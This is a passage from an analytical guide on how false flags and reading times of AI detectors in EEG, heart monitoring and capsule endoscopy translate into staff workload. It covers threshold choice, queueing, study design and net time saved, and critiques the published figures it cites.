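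### Flags per event and flags per recording

Some studies count every false event and others count every recording with at least one. The two can differ enormously for the same workload.

At 5.5 false flags per 24 hours, the implanted EEG detector produces about 38 a week for a patient who wears it constantly. Patients in the study by Viana and colleagues recorded for a median of 18.8 hours a day, which would reduce this to about 30. Scoring the detector by whether each patient-week contained any false flag would not measure how much checking is needed, because almost every week would fail.

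*Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography* (2026) tested a model on 1,039 heart recordings, most about a day long, from Kuopio University Hospital in Finland. The model looked for atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, a related but more regular rhythm. It flagged all 142 recordings that contained either rhythm and only 11 of the 897 that did not, so about 93% of the flagged recordings were true positives.

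These figures imply that about 147 of every 1,000 similar recordings would be flagged, 11 of them wrongly. Review time is harder to estimate, because one flagged recording may contain a single episode or dozens, and the reviewer has to look at enough of them to be sure. The model also covers only two rhythms, so someone still has to look for others, such as ventricular tachycardia and second-degree block, which appeared in 49 and 33 of the 915 recordings with a cardiologist's statement.

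The number of flags per recording also depends on its length. If each day carried the same independent 1.2% risk of a false flag, about 16% of two-week recordings from patients without either rhythm would get at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because nine of the 11 false positives came from patients with other rhythm disturbances, who would be likely to trigger false flags on later days too.

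The table converts the published rates to a full day of recording.

| Detector | What the study counted | Published rate | Per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG discharges, 2023 network | True and false flags | 7.1 per hour | 170 |
| EEG discharges, SpikeNet2 | False flags, at 90% sensitivity | 9 per hour | 216 |
| EEG discharges with video, three centres | False flags, at 80% sensitivity | 0.16–0.31 per minute | 230–446 |
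| Seizures, implanted EEG | False flags, at 89% sensitivity | 5.5 per 24 hours | 5.5 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter, Kuopio model | Recordings with any false flag | 11 of 897 recordings | About 0.012 |

Much of the difference comes from the type of event being detected. A discharge lasts a fraction of a second and resembles many harmless spikes, while a seizure or an episode of atrial fibrillation lasts long enough for a detector to require more evidence before flagging it.

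### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold adds more false flags per extra true finding as sensitivity approaches 100%, because the last few true findings look the most like normal signal.

SpikeNet2 scores each hour of recording as 3,600 one-second windows. A simple model assumes that the scores of discharges and of normal windows follow two bell curves of the same width. The measured result of nine false flags an hour at 90% sensitivity then determines the distance between the curves, which we can use to calculate the other rows.

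| Discharges flagged | False flags per hour | False flags in 24 hours | Minutes to check at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 48 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 216 | 18 |
| 95% | 26 | 624 | 52 |

Only the 90% row is based on a measurement. The others are estimates, and real scores rarely follow exact bell curves, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer for the measured curve. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% finds ten more discharges in every hundred and adds 14 minutes of review, while raising it from 90% to 95% finds five more and adds 34 minutes.

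Whether those five matter depends on how many discharges the patient has. If a recording contains three, and the detector catches each with 80% probability, the chance of missing all of them is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or under 1%. A high threshold may therefore be good enough for deciding whether a recording contains any discharges. If it contains only one, the chance of missing it is 20%.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster in particular patients. The Kuopio model detected 96.4% of the hours of atrial fibrillation and flutter, but in five recordings it detected less than half. All nine recordings in which it detected less than 90% had atrial flutter with a regular pattern of conduction, which hides the characteristic waves. In the implanted EEG study, sensitivity ranged from 48% to 94.6% across the middle half of patients, and the researchers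 read the whole recording for patients whose detector caught fewer than 80% of seizures. A detector can repeatedly miss a patient's seizures if they look unusual, and its average sensitivity doesn't show this.

Ma and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that suits the workflow, rather than seeking a single acceptable rate of false flags. They suggest judging the threshold by false flags per recording for a 20-minute test, and by false flags per hour, how those flags cluster, and total review time for a day-long one. In intensive care, alarms per patient per day and alarm fatigue matter more. By the same reasoning, a heart-monitoring service could accept many false flags for ventricular tachycardia, where a miss can be fatal, and far fewer for brief runs of extra beats. The most direct way to choose a threshold is to run the detector at several thresholds on local recordings that staff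 have already read in full, and count the flags and misses at each.

Other changes can cut false flags at a smaller cost:

- Minimum length. The Kuopio model ignores episodes shorter than 30 seconds, the usual definition of a clinically relevant one. Shorter episodes never reach a reader.
- Merging. The same model joins episodes less than four minutes apart, so a patient who goes in and out of atrial fibrillation generates fewer flags.
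- Training on mistakes. Li and colleagues ran early versions of SpikeNet2 over EEGs without discharges, collected 52,836 false alarms over 11 rounds, and retrained it to treat them as normal.
- Extra signals. In the three-centre study, adding video helped the detector to recognise movement, and removed 24% of false flags at 95% sensitivity.

### From flags to staff hours

*The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* predicts that long-term EEG will produce more data than current interpretation services can handle. Whether a particular service can cope depends on its utilisation, which is the review time needed divided by the staff time available.

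The total workload is the mean number of flags per patient multiplied by the number of patients, so the estimate should use the mean. Many studies report the median, which can be much lower when a few patients generate most of the flags. Remvig, Duun-Henriksen and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting temporal lobe seizures in ultra long-term subcutaneous EEG*, tested an implanted EEG detector on nine people with epilepsy and found a median of 2.4 false flags per 24 hours (range 2.0 to 13.0). McWilliam and colleagues quote a mean of 5.5, also from nine people with epilepsy, possibly the same ones.

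The 33 participants planned in the British trial would generate about 550 false flags a week based on the median, or about 1,270 based on the mean. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 4.6 or 10.6 hours. Technicians would do most of this work, because in the trial they remove suspected false flags before the clinician sees the recording. They can spread it over several days because the clinician receives a summary only once a week.

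Reviews for implanted heart monitors are harder to postpone because alerts arrive daily and some are urgent. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* gives figures for a clinic following 600 patients. Monitors without AI filtering produced 8,889 alerts that needed no action over 21 months, and the researchers projected that staff would spend 1,674 hours on them. That is about 98 alerts a week at 11.3 minutes each, the same average that Seiler and colleagues timed in European clinics.

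If the clinic sets aside four hours every weekday for these alerts, staff can clear 21 a day. Every day, including weekends, 14 alerts arrive. The table assumes that each day's alerts arrive before staff start work.

| Day | Waiting from earlier days | New | Cleared | Left at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 28 | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| Tuesday | 21 | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| Wednesday | 14 | 14 | 21 | 7 |
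| Thursday | 7 | 14 | 21 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The week's work takes 18.5 hours and the clinic has 20 hours of staff time, a utilisation of 92%. Even so, the clinic has a backlog on three days out of five, and some of Sunday's alerts wait until Tuesday. All the alerts in this example turned out to need no action, but staff can't know that before reviewing them, and an alert for a real arrhythmia would wait in the same queue unless the software moved it to the front.

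If nobody works on a Monday public holiday, 56 alerts are waiting on Tuesday morning and 14 remain on Friday evening. The clinic has spare capacity for only seven alerts in a normal week, so it needs two more weeks to catch up. With five hours of review a day instead of four, utilisation falls to 74%, staff can handle 26 alerts a day, and the clinic clears the holiday backlog by Friday.

Unpredictable arrivals make a busy service slower still. Under the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the average wait before review starts is:

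> Average wait = minutes per flag × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If each alert takes 11.3 minutes to review, the formula gives an average wait of 32 minutes at 74% utilisation, 130 minutes at 92%, and more than nine hours at 98%. It covers only staffed hours, so unstaffed nights and weekends add to these waits.

Reducing the number of flags helps in the same way as adding staff. In the same projection, monitors with AI filtering produced 3,693 alerts needing no action, about 41 a week. After a weekend, about 17 of these would be waiting, and staff could clear them in just over three hours on Monday. The staff saving is projected from alert counts, and the clinic would also need time for alerts that do require action.

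A staffing plan needs a turnaround target for each type of flag as well as a weekly total. For a weekly seizure count, an average over the week may be enough. For possible ventricular tachycardia, the plan should limit the longest time the queue goes unchecked, because spare capacity on Monday doesn't help a patient whose alert arrives on Saturday morning.

### When a limit leaves events unread

A service that cannot keep up with its flags may be tempted to cap the number it accepts, but a cap can cause problems. This happened with a heart monitor sold in the United States, which had a built-in cap for technical reasons unrelated to staffing.

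The Zio AT patch, made by iRhythm, records the heart's rhythm and sends suspected arrhythmias to a monitoring centre while the patient is still wearing it. In a warning letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that the device could send only 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected events before it stopped transmitting. Over a 14-day recording, 500 events is about 36 a day, or one and a half an hour.

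The company expected patients to reach the limit only rarely, but complaints showed that it happened more often. FDA inspectors found 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that were serious enough for immediate notification but that doctors did not hear about during the recording (FDA, 2022). In one, a patient had 32 minutes of sustained ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later. The complaints included two deaths, according to the warning letter, which does not say that earlier notification would have prevented them.

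Such a cap keeps the earliest events and drops later ones, however dangerous they are. False detections probably count towards the cap, since the device sends events before anyone has checked them, so a patient with a noisy signal could reach it before the first real arrhythmia.

The FDA objected in particular that the labelling did not tell doctors or patients about the limit. iRhythm called the limit a design limitation, and said that it notified the healthcare provider as the limit approached and offered to replace the patch. The FDA replied that doctors need to understand the limit before a patient reaches it. A review service that limits its flags, whether by a software setting or by how many its staff can read, has the same duty to tell the referring doctor what happens to flags beyond the limit.

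The inspectors also found recordings that had reached the company but that nobody could read, because the system held back data when a patient's registration was incomplete. In some cases, the missing details concerned billing or insurance. Some of the doctors had asked to be notified immediately of life-threatening rhythms. A service should measure turnaround from when the data arrive, because measuring from when a recording enters the reading queue would miss these delays.

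## Timing the review with and without AI

Estimating staff time from the number of flags requires knowing how long people take to review recordings with and without the AI. Published figures are a weak substitute for local timing because they vary so much. In three studies of small-bowel capsule videos, AI cut reading time by 86%, 52% and 23%. Much of this variation comes from differences in playback speed, video length, and how the researchers timed the reading.

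### Running a reading-time study

In the simplest sound design, readers review each recording twice, once with AI and once without, so that a long or messy recording affects both times equally. However, a reader may remember where an ulcer was and finish the second reading sooner, with or without AI. Giving the second reading to someone else avoids this, but one of the two readers may simply be faster.

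In a crossover design, each reader reviews some videos with AI and others without, so differences in speed between readers don't distort the measured saving. Suppose reader A takes 20 minutes per video without AI, reader B takes 30, and AI halves the time for each. If B does all the unassisted readings and A does all the AI-assisted ones, the averages are 30 and 10 minutes, and AI seems to save 67%. If each reads half of the videos with AI and the other half without, the averages are 25 and 12.5 minutes, and the measured saving is the true 50%.

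Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, used this design for 249 capsule videos from six Japanese hospitals. One endoscopist read 125 videos with AI and the other 124 without it, and a second endoscopist did the reverse, so neither saw a video twice. The researchers split the videos by case number. A random split would have been safer because case numbers may follow hospital or date. Two readers are also too few to show how much the time saved varies from person to person.

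A small service with only one reader to spare can have that person do both readings, if several weeks separate them and a random half of the recordings get the AI-assisted reading first. When the ordinary reading always comes first, any memory of the video biases the comparison towards the AI. Mixing the two kinds of reading within each session also helps, because people speed up as they go. In the fatigue experiment by Beg and colleagues described earlier, readers were 25% faster on the sixth video than on the first.

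The five American cardiologists in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* read 100 heart ultrasound studies before they learned anything about the AI, and then another 100 with its results on screen. This order keeps the AI from influencing the unassisted readings, but the cardiologists had practiced with the study's forms on 100 cases before the assisted readings began.

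Readers can see whether the AI is running, so researchers can't blind them to that. Researchers can still keep readers from knowing what the other reading found, and keep whoever settles disagreements from knowing which reading each finding came from.

The sample should reflect ordinary work, which usually means using consecutive recordings. Half of the first 100 patients in the heart ultrasound study had a severely narrowed valve, which suits a test of accuracy but not of workload. AI-assisted reading takes longer when there are more flags, so a sample rich in disease makes it look slower than it would be on a normal list. Leaving out recordings with poor bowel preparation or a noisy signal probably makes AI-assisted reading look faster. Recordings on which the software fails should stay in the sample, with the time for a full ordinary reading included in the AI-assisted total.

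Published comparisons of review with and without AI are hardest to interpret on timing. *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model* compares 0.24 seconds per ECG for the AI with about 23 seconds for each of two physicians. The 0.24 seconds is computing time, and a doctor who checks the AI's answer still has to look at the trace. Triantafyllou and colleagues mention a colon capsule detector that processes 65 frames a second, and equate this with a 13-minute review of a 50,000-frame video. Computing time affects how soon a report is ready, but it does not measure how long a reader needs.

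Timing should start when the reader opens the recording and stop when they sign the report. Intermediate times, such as those after marking the landmarks and after viewing the last image, show which part of the work the AI shortened. The total should exclude interruptions and count the time of everyone who works on the recording, including any pre-reader.

### When a few recordings take very long

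Usually, most recordings are quick to read and a few take very long, which raises the mean above the median. If nine recordings take 3 minutes each and a tenth takes 40, the median is 3 minutes and the mean is 6.7. Someone who planned from the median would set aside 30 minutes for all ten, but reading them takes 67.

Staffing plans therefore need the mean review time, as they need the mean flag count. The median is better for telling a reader how long a typical recording will take.

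The mean and median can also give different pictures of what AI saves. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of a much shorter test, the median interpretation time fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds per case and the mean fell from 28.0 to 9.5 seconds. The mean saving was about six times the median saving because much of the gain came from cases that had been very slow. For one reader, the slowest quarter of cases took at least 40 seconds each without AI and at least 4 seconds each with it. Two other readers did not speed up at all, which the pooled figures don't show. A study should report the mean, the median, the spread, and the results for each reader.

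### The European study of 133 patients

The two 2026 studies described below compare their results with those of an earlier study by Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024). *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding* enrolled 137 patients at 14 European centres in 2021 and analysed 133. All had anaemia and suspected small-bowel bleeding, and upper and lower endoscopy had found no cause. They swallowed a NaviCam capsule, whose software, ProScan, picks out frames that look abnormal and hides the rest.

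A doctor at the patient's own hospital always read the video first, without AI, at 10 frames a second in the small bowel and 20 elsewhere. The researchers then removed the patient's details and sent the video to a randomly chosen centre, where another reader, who did not know the first result, watched only ProScan's selection at 2 to 5 frames a second. The 22 readers had each read at least 500 capsule videos. The stopwatch ran while they watched and captured images, and they labelled the findings afterwards.

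| | Standard reading | AI-assisted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Small bowel, mean minutes | 33.7 | 3.8 |
| Small bowel, median minutes | 28 | 3 |
| Whole digestive tract, mean minutes | 43.5 | 6.0 |
| Whole digestive tract, median minutes | 37.75 | 5 |
| Images in the video, mean | 28,810 | 1,199 |

Sending the video to another centre meant that the second reader could not have been faster from remembering it, but the two readings still differed in ways unrelated to the software. The first reader was responsible for the patient and had the full clinical history, which may have encouraged a slower and more careful reading. The second reader worked from an anonymous video and was not responsible for the patient. These differences might account for a few minutes of the gap in reading time, but hardly for 30.

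The analysis excluded one patient because ProScan failed on the video. In practice, that patient would have needed a full reading, so a hospital should expect an average slightly above 6.0 minutes.

The spread of the reading times helps in estimating how many recordings a local study needs. The standard readings of the small bowel had a standard deviation of 22.9 minutes, so estimating their mean to within 5 minutes with 95% confidence takes about (1.96 × 22.9 ÷ 5)², or 81 recordings. The AI-assisted readings had a standard deviation of only 3.3 minutes, so 42 recordings are enough to estimate their mean to within one minute.

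The faster readings also found lesions in more patients. Spada and colleagues counted lesions with a high (P2) or moderate (P1) potential to bleed. Standard readers found at least one in 83 patients (62.4%) and AI-assisted readers in 98 (73.7%). A board of five experts reviewed all the videos and found them in 105. Most of the gain from AI was in P1 lesions. Standard readers found P2 lesions in 55 patients and AI-assisted readers in 58, too small a difference to show that AI-assisted reading was at least as good for P2 lesions. Spada and colleagues also note that doctors now consider red spots, which count as P1, clinically irrelevant.

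Standard readers missed 128 of 364 lesions, and AI-assisted readers missed 44. The board later found 42 of those 44 in the shortened video. The software had left out only two, a small blood-vessel growth and a red spot. The readers had overlooked the other 42 even though they were watching a short video at low speed, so a better detector would not have prevented those misses.

That makes ProScan's own sensitivity 362 out of 364, or 99.5%, but this figure is too high. Of the 364 lesions, 192 appeared in both kinds of reading, 128 only in the AI-assisted readings, and 44 only in the standard ones. The board's list therefore contains no lesion that both readers missed. This means the count excludes any lesion that ProScan hid and the standard reader overlooked.

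The choice of reference can also make the AI look less accurate than it is. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Capsule Endoscopy Versus Conventional Capsule Endoscopy* (Dhali, Kipkorir and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 14 studies, lists a specificity of only 56% for AI-assisted reading in this study, a figure calculated by treating the standard reading as correct. The standard readers found nothing in 50 patients, and the AI-assisted readers found nothing in 28 of them (56%) and lesions in the other 22. The board confirmed all 22, so specificity measured against the board was 100%. A timing study that uses the standard reading as its reference will count every extra true finding as a false positive.

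The manufacturer, AnX Robotica, supplied capsule systems to centres that lacked them and gave some centres free capsules. Three of the five board members received fees from the company for their work on the adjudication committee, and a fourth received support for travel or meetings. According to the article, the funders had no role in the design, analysis or writing. The company's involvement matters more for the board's judgments about which lesions were real than for the stopwatch times.

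### Two studies from 2026

Later results show smaller time savings. Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, followed 242 patients at two British centres who swallowed a MiroCam capsule with a camera at each end. Nearly half had suspected Crohn's disease, so the findings were more varied than in the bleeding study. With AI, mean reading time fell by 52%, from 38.1 to 18.3 minutes.

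Seven experienced readers shared the videos. They read them first in the standard way, then again with AI, in random order, after a gap of a few weeks to months. Mushtaq and colleagues acknowledge that memory could have helped the second reading. The recorded times included only active viewing, not marking landmarks or annotating images. IntroMedic, which makes the capsule, provided devices and software but no funding, and one author works at the Korean hospital where the developers gathered the AI's training images.

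Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that AI kept sensitivity about the same (95.3%, against 96.5% for standard reading) and raised specificity from 85.3% to 96.5%, but the two percentages for standard reading seem to have been swapped. By the paper's own counts, standard readers missed 19 of the 128 patients with a diagnostic finding, a sensitivity of 85.2%, and AI-assisted readers missed six, a sensitivity of 95.3%. If the percentages were swapped, AI helped readers find more disease and made no difference to false alarms.

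Miyazono and colleagues tested SEE-AI, an open-source detector their group developed. It draws a box around any possible lesion, and the readers still watched the entire small-bowel video. With SEE-AI, mean reading time fell 23%, from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes, and sensitivity for the 1,550 lesions rose from 86.4% to 98.8%.

SEE-AI drew an average of 1,470 boxes per video, and 63% of them did not mark a lesion. Readers must have dismissed most of these at a glance, because they still finished faster than without AI. Miyazono and colleagues caution that less experienced readers may find so many boxes tiring. Extracting the video and producing the marked version also took about an hour per case. Most of that is presumably computing, but somebody has to export, convert and upload the file, which could use up much of the 4.2 minutes saved on reading.

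| | Spada and colleagues | Mushtaq and colleagues | Miyazono and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 133 | 242 | 249 |
| Readers | 22 | 7 | 2 |
| Order | Standard always first | Standard always first | Each reader alternated between methods |
| Who read the video again | Someone at another centre | The same reader, weeks to months later | The other reader |
| What the clock covered | Watching and capturing images | Active viewing only | Total reading time for the small bowel |
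| What the AI did | Hid unselected images | Removed most images | Marked images and hid none |

### Why the savings differ

Much of the difference between the studies follows from one formula.

> Viewing minutes = images in the video ÷ (images viewed per second × 60)

The table calculates the readers' average speeds, including pauses, from the published image counts and times. The speeds for the study by Miyazono and colleagues are rougher because it reports a median image count but a mean time.

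| Study | Images, standard → AI | Minutes, standard → AI | Images per second, standard → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spada and colleagues, whole tract | 28,810 → 1,199 | 43.5 → 6.0 | 11 → 3.3 |
| Mushtaq and colleagues | 96,700 → 15,364 | 38.1 → 18.3 | 42 → 14 |
| Miyazono and colleagues | 10,071 → 10,071 | 17.9 → 13.7 | 9 → 12 |

In the two studies where the software removed images, the readers had to slow to about a third of their usual speed. When the software drops near-duplicates, a lesion that appeared in several neighbouring frames may remain in only one or two, and a reader at normal speed could miss it. For this reason, Mushtaq and colleagues limited AI-assisted reading to 10 frames a second, compared with 20 for standard reading, which showed two or four views at once.

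Slower reading offsets part of the time saved by removing images. The software in the British study removed 84% of the images (the article's figure of 77.9% does not match its own counts), but reading time fell by only 52%. At their usual 42 images a second, the readers would have finished the remaining images in 6 minutes instead of 18. The European study's protocol allowed either 5 or 2 frames a second, at which 1,199 images take 4 or 10 minutes respectively. A service that uses the same software at a different playback speed should expect a different time saving.

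In the Japanese study, the readers viewed every image, so the AI could save time only by letting them go faster, which they did by about 30%. Marking images instead of hiding them limits the time a service can save, though choosing between the two is a separate decision with its own risks.

How much time AI can save also depends on how long readers take without it. The Japanese videos covered only the small bowel and had far fewer images than the others, and readers needed only 17.9 minutes without AI. Miyazono and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two generations of the same capsule, in which beginners needed 40.2 minutes with the older model and 23.7 with the newer one, and experts needed 23.2 and 11.1. The same task can therefore take anywhere from 11 to 40 minutes without AI, so a 20-minute saving is impossible for the fastest readers.

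All the readers in these three studies were experienced. A service that relies on trainees might save more minutes per video because trainees read more slowly, but they may also take longer to dismiss false flags. None of the studies tested this.

### Converting minutes into recordings per day

Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, reviewed eight comparisons of AI-assisted and standard reading, including the one by Spada and colleagues. Reading time was 20 to 58 minutes shorter per video with AI, a reduction of 50 to 92%. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. Most of the studies always did the standard reading first.

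None of the eight studies measured what happened to patients afterwards, such as how soon they received treatment, whether they needed a transfusion, whether they bled again, or what their care cost. Faster reading could lead to earlier treatment if the queue for reading delays it. If patients mostly wait for the capsule test itself or the procedure that follows, saving half an hour of reading will not help them much.

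The review also converts minutes into the number of videos one person could read in an eight-hour day. For the European study, it gives 14.2 without AI and 126.3 with it. These are 480 minutes divided by 33.7 and by 3.8, so they assume that the reader spends the whole day reading, with no time for opening files, marking the stomach and colon, or writing reports. The next table relaxes the assumptions one at a time. The 10 minutes of other work per video is illustrative.

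| What fills the day | Videos per day, standard | Videos per day, AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, small bowel only | 14.2 | 126.3 | 8.9 |
| 8 hours, whole tract | 11.0 | 80.0 | 7.3 |
| 8 hours, whole tract, plus 10 minutes of other work per video | 9.0 | 30.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 hours, whole tract, plus 10 minutes of other work per video | 6.7 | 22.5 | 3.3 |

Ten minutes of unavoidable work per video cuts the gain from about sevenfold to about threefold. Even 30 videos a day is a lot for one person, since experienced readers in Beg and colleagues' fatigue experiment found fewer lesions after the first video.

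For two of the studies, Al-Juhani and colleagues calculate videos per day by dividing 480 minutes by a median time, which for one study gives 252.6 videos, or one every 1.9 minutes. Daily totals, like staffing plans, depend on the mean. In the European study, using the median of 3 minutes would give 160 videos a day instead of 126. Another row in the review gives times of 23.0 and 2.0 minutes for a study that the review elsewhere describes as rarely reporting reading time, so that row is best ignored.

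The review's other conversion is more dependable because it uses a difference instead of a ratio, so work that takes the same time with or without AI cancels out. It subtracts 3.8 minutes from 33.7 and multiplies by 100 to calculate that AI frees 49.8 reader-hours per 100 videos in the European study.

Averages across studies are less useful for planning. Dhali and colleagues' meta-analysis, which covers literature up to November 2024, gives a mean reading time of 43.9 minutes without AI and 5.7 minutes with it, but the standard deviation without AI is 27.8 minutes. The studies used different capsules, readers and playback speeds. The meta-analysis also reports a pooled specificity of 54% for AI-assisted reading, which is lower than the specificity of every individual study in its table and therefore impossible for a weighted average.

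### Targets for colon capsules

The August 2026 position statement on colon capsules by Triantafyllou and colleagues, from the Artificial Intelligence in Capsule Endoscopy (AICE) consortium, sets numerical targets that a timing study can use. AI must at least halve reading time, as mentioned earlier, and ideally cut it by 85%. Lesion detection must stay within 5 percentage points of ordinary reading. The software should raise no more false positives than experienced readers do, and ideally fewer than five per examination.

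These are expert opinions. The group voted on each statement, and 95.8% supported the reading-time requirement while 83.3% supported the one on false positives. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe the values as research benchmarks that need prospective testing before anyone makes them a condition for adoption.

The European small-bowel study meets both levels of the reading-time target, at 86% for the whole tract. The British small-bowel study just meets the minimum, as predicted. The Japanese study falls short of it, although its readers found many more lesions with the AI. CESCAIL, the British colon capsule study, reached 82% for the clinician's time alone.

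A percentage target is also harder to meet for readers who are already fast. To halve 17.9 minutes while still watching all 10,071 images, the Japanese readers would have needed to view 19 images a second, nearly twice the 10 a second that European guidance recommends for the small bowel in single view. An 85% cut would have required more than 60 a second, so a design in which a person watches the whole video effectively cannot meet the higher target. A hospital with fast readers may prefer a target in minutes.

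Whether software meets the false-positive target depends on what counts as one false positive. SEE-AI drew about 930 false boxes per video, far above the target of five. It also drew about 87 boxes for each real lesion, because the same lesion appears in many frames. If false boxes cluster in the same way, 930 boxes would amount to around 11 separate objects. The readers rejected almost all of the false boxes, so the final reports contained hardly any false findings. Triantafyllou and colleagues ask for counts per examination and discuss the time spent checking flags, so they probably mean the software's output before anyone has reviewed it. They do not say whether a run of frames showing the same object counts once or many times. The number of separate objects a reader has to judge would be a more useful figure for a buyer.

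### Heart and brain recordings

Several recent studies of heart recordings did not time the review. *The inclusion of a Holter Reading software in the clinical practice* (2025) compared the Cardiologs software with cardiologists on 498 Holter recordings from three Spanish hospitals. The abstract reports a negative predictive value (the share of recordings called normal that are normal) of 99.5% and concludes that the software could save time by identifying normal recordings, but it gives no reading times. Agreement was weak or poor for some of the other measurements, so cardiologists would probably need to check those themselves, which would reduce any time saved. The journal published a correction in June 2026, and anyone who uses the study's figures should take them from the corrected version.

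In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery*, six clinicians reviewed patients' transmitted data every day, including weekends. The researchers counted 6.5 teleconsultations per patient over the 30-day programme, but did not record how long the teleconsultations or the reviews took. Recording when each daily review started and stopped would have been a small change to the protocol.

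*Revolutionizing electrocardiography*, a review, reports that AI-based analysis of 1,000 Holter recordings was 25% faster than analysis with a conventional system. This appears to be the work by Fiorina and colleagues described earlier, in which electrophysiologists needed a median of 6.0 minutes with conventional software, so the saving would be about 1.5 minutes. A modest saving makes sense because conventional software already summarizes the Holter recording and the AI only improves that summary, whereas a capsule reader without AI has to watch the video.

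When savings are this small, the result can depend on which steps are timed. If AI saves 90 seconds of review but the recording takes a minute longer to load, or the cardiologist has to copy the findings into a second system, most of the gain disappears. Timing that starts only when the first trace appears on screen would miss the loading delay. Seiler and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of implanted heart monitors by timing the whole task.

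EEG studies need a timed comparison as well. The time saving reported for the ultrafast review of 100 ambulatory recordings was calculated from an ordinary reading time that appears to be assumed. Timing a second expert reading even 30 of the recordings in full would have established the baseline.

For long EEGs, researchers should also report review time in minutes per 24 hours of recording, since recording lengths vary so much. They should state the question the reader had to answer, because the time measured for a yes-or-no reading will be too short for a clinic that needs a count.

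## Calculating the net time saved across a service

A timing study measures how many minutes AI saves one reader on one recording. The net time saved across a service is the total of these savings over a year, minus the time that everyone involved spends on work added by the AI pathway.

> Net time saved = reading time saved − pre-reading − false-flag follow-up − audit − technical failures − training − upkeep

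Each term is a yearly total across all roles, including staff at outside companies. Reading time saved is the number of recordings multiplied by the difference between the clinician's time per recording without AI and with it. The time with AI includes dismissing false flags during the review, so false-flag follow-up means only what happens after a false flag gets past the reviewer, such as a phone call or an unnecessary appointment. Audit is the reading of material that the AI suppressed or did not flag. Technical failures are recordings that the software cannot process, so someone reads them without AI. Upkeep includes checking results after a software update and reporting faults. If the measured reading time already includes the pre-reader's time, subtracting pre-reading would count it twice.

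The table applies the formula to a hospital that reads 300 colon capsule videos a year. The clinician's reading times, 47.3 minutes without AI and 8.7 with it, come from the CESCAIL study described earlier. The other figures are illustrative.

| Term | Assumption | Doctors, hours | Nurses, hours | Other staff, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time saved | 38.6 minutes per video | +193 | | |
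| Pre-reading | 20 minutes per video | | −100 | |
| False-flag follow-up | 10 minutes for each of 30 patients | | −5 | |
| Audit | 15 videos read in full | −12 | | |
| Technical failures | 6 videos read without AI | −4 | | |
| Training, first year | 8 hours for each group | −8 | −8 | |
| Upkeep | 1 hour a month | | | −12 |
| Net | | +169 | −113 | −12 |

Clinicians' reading time per video fell by 82%, but across all roles the hospital saves 44 hours, or 19% of the 237 hours its clinicians used to spend reading. The net saving depends most on pre-reading time, and would disappear if pre-reading took 29 minutes per video instead of 20.

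### Minutes, hours and money

The 44 hours are a net total across doctors and nurses, so the hospital could not reassign them as free time. Its doctors save a little over three hours a week, while its nurses need more than two extra hours a week.

A service can use saved hours for other work when the person who gains them has other work waiting and the time comes in blocks long enough to do it. A doctor who reads capsule videos in one weekly session can shorten the session and see patients instead. Scattered savings of five minutes tend not to lead to extra work being done.

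A hospital saves money only if it pays for less, for example through less overtime, a smaller contract with a reading company or a vacancy it no longer needs to fill. It also has to pay for the software. Because a doctor's hour costs more than a nurse's, a pathway that moves work from doctors to nurses could save money even if the net time saved is near zero. A pathway could also free hundreds of hours and save no money, because everyone stays on the payroll and does more useful work. That may be better for patients, but a business case shouldn't count the freed hours as cash savings.

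Two recent studies of implanted heart monitors estimate the time saved across a whole service. Both include only the first term of the formula, and neither timed it directly.

### The Scottish heart monitor study

*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) followed 445 patients at four Scottish hospitals, nearly all of whom had a monitor because of fainting. On 25 May 2025 the service switched on AccuRhythm AI, software from the device maker Medtronic that hides atrial fibrillation and pause alerts it classifies as false. The study compared the same patients' alerts in the 12 months before and the 12 months after.

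The number of alerts that staff had to review fell from 4,261 in the first period to 2,509 in the second, a drop of 1,752, or 41%. The AI suppressed only 1,007 alerts, so something else accounts for the other 745. Without the AI, staff would have had 3,516 alerts to review in the second period, so it reduced that number by 29%. The abstract wrongly pairs this 29% with the fall from 4,261 to 2,509.

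The count of suppressed alerts is better evidence than the before-and-after comparison, because it does not depend on what else changed between the two periods. The study's significance test covers the whole fall of 3.9 alerts per patient (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 7.5), including the 745 alerts that the AI did not remove.

The dates also conflict with the study design. A twelve-month second period starting at activation on 25 May 2025 would end in late May 2026, but the article appeared on 22 April 2026, and the team presented the work on 14 April, according to the congress listing for *Use of artificial intelligence algorithm to increase productivity in ILR monitoring* (2026). Either the second period was shorter than a year or the activation date is wrong. Activation may have been earlier, since Medtronic (2024) expected to release the filter in Europe later in 2024 for the model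 that most of these patients had, but Alexander and colleagues give only the May 2025 date.

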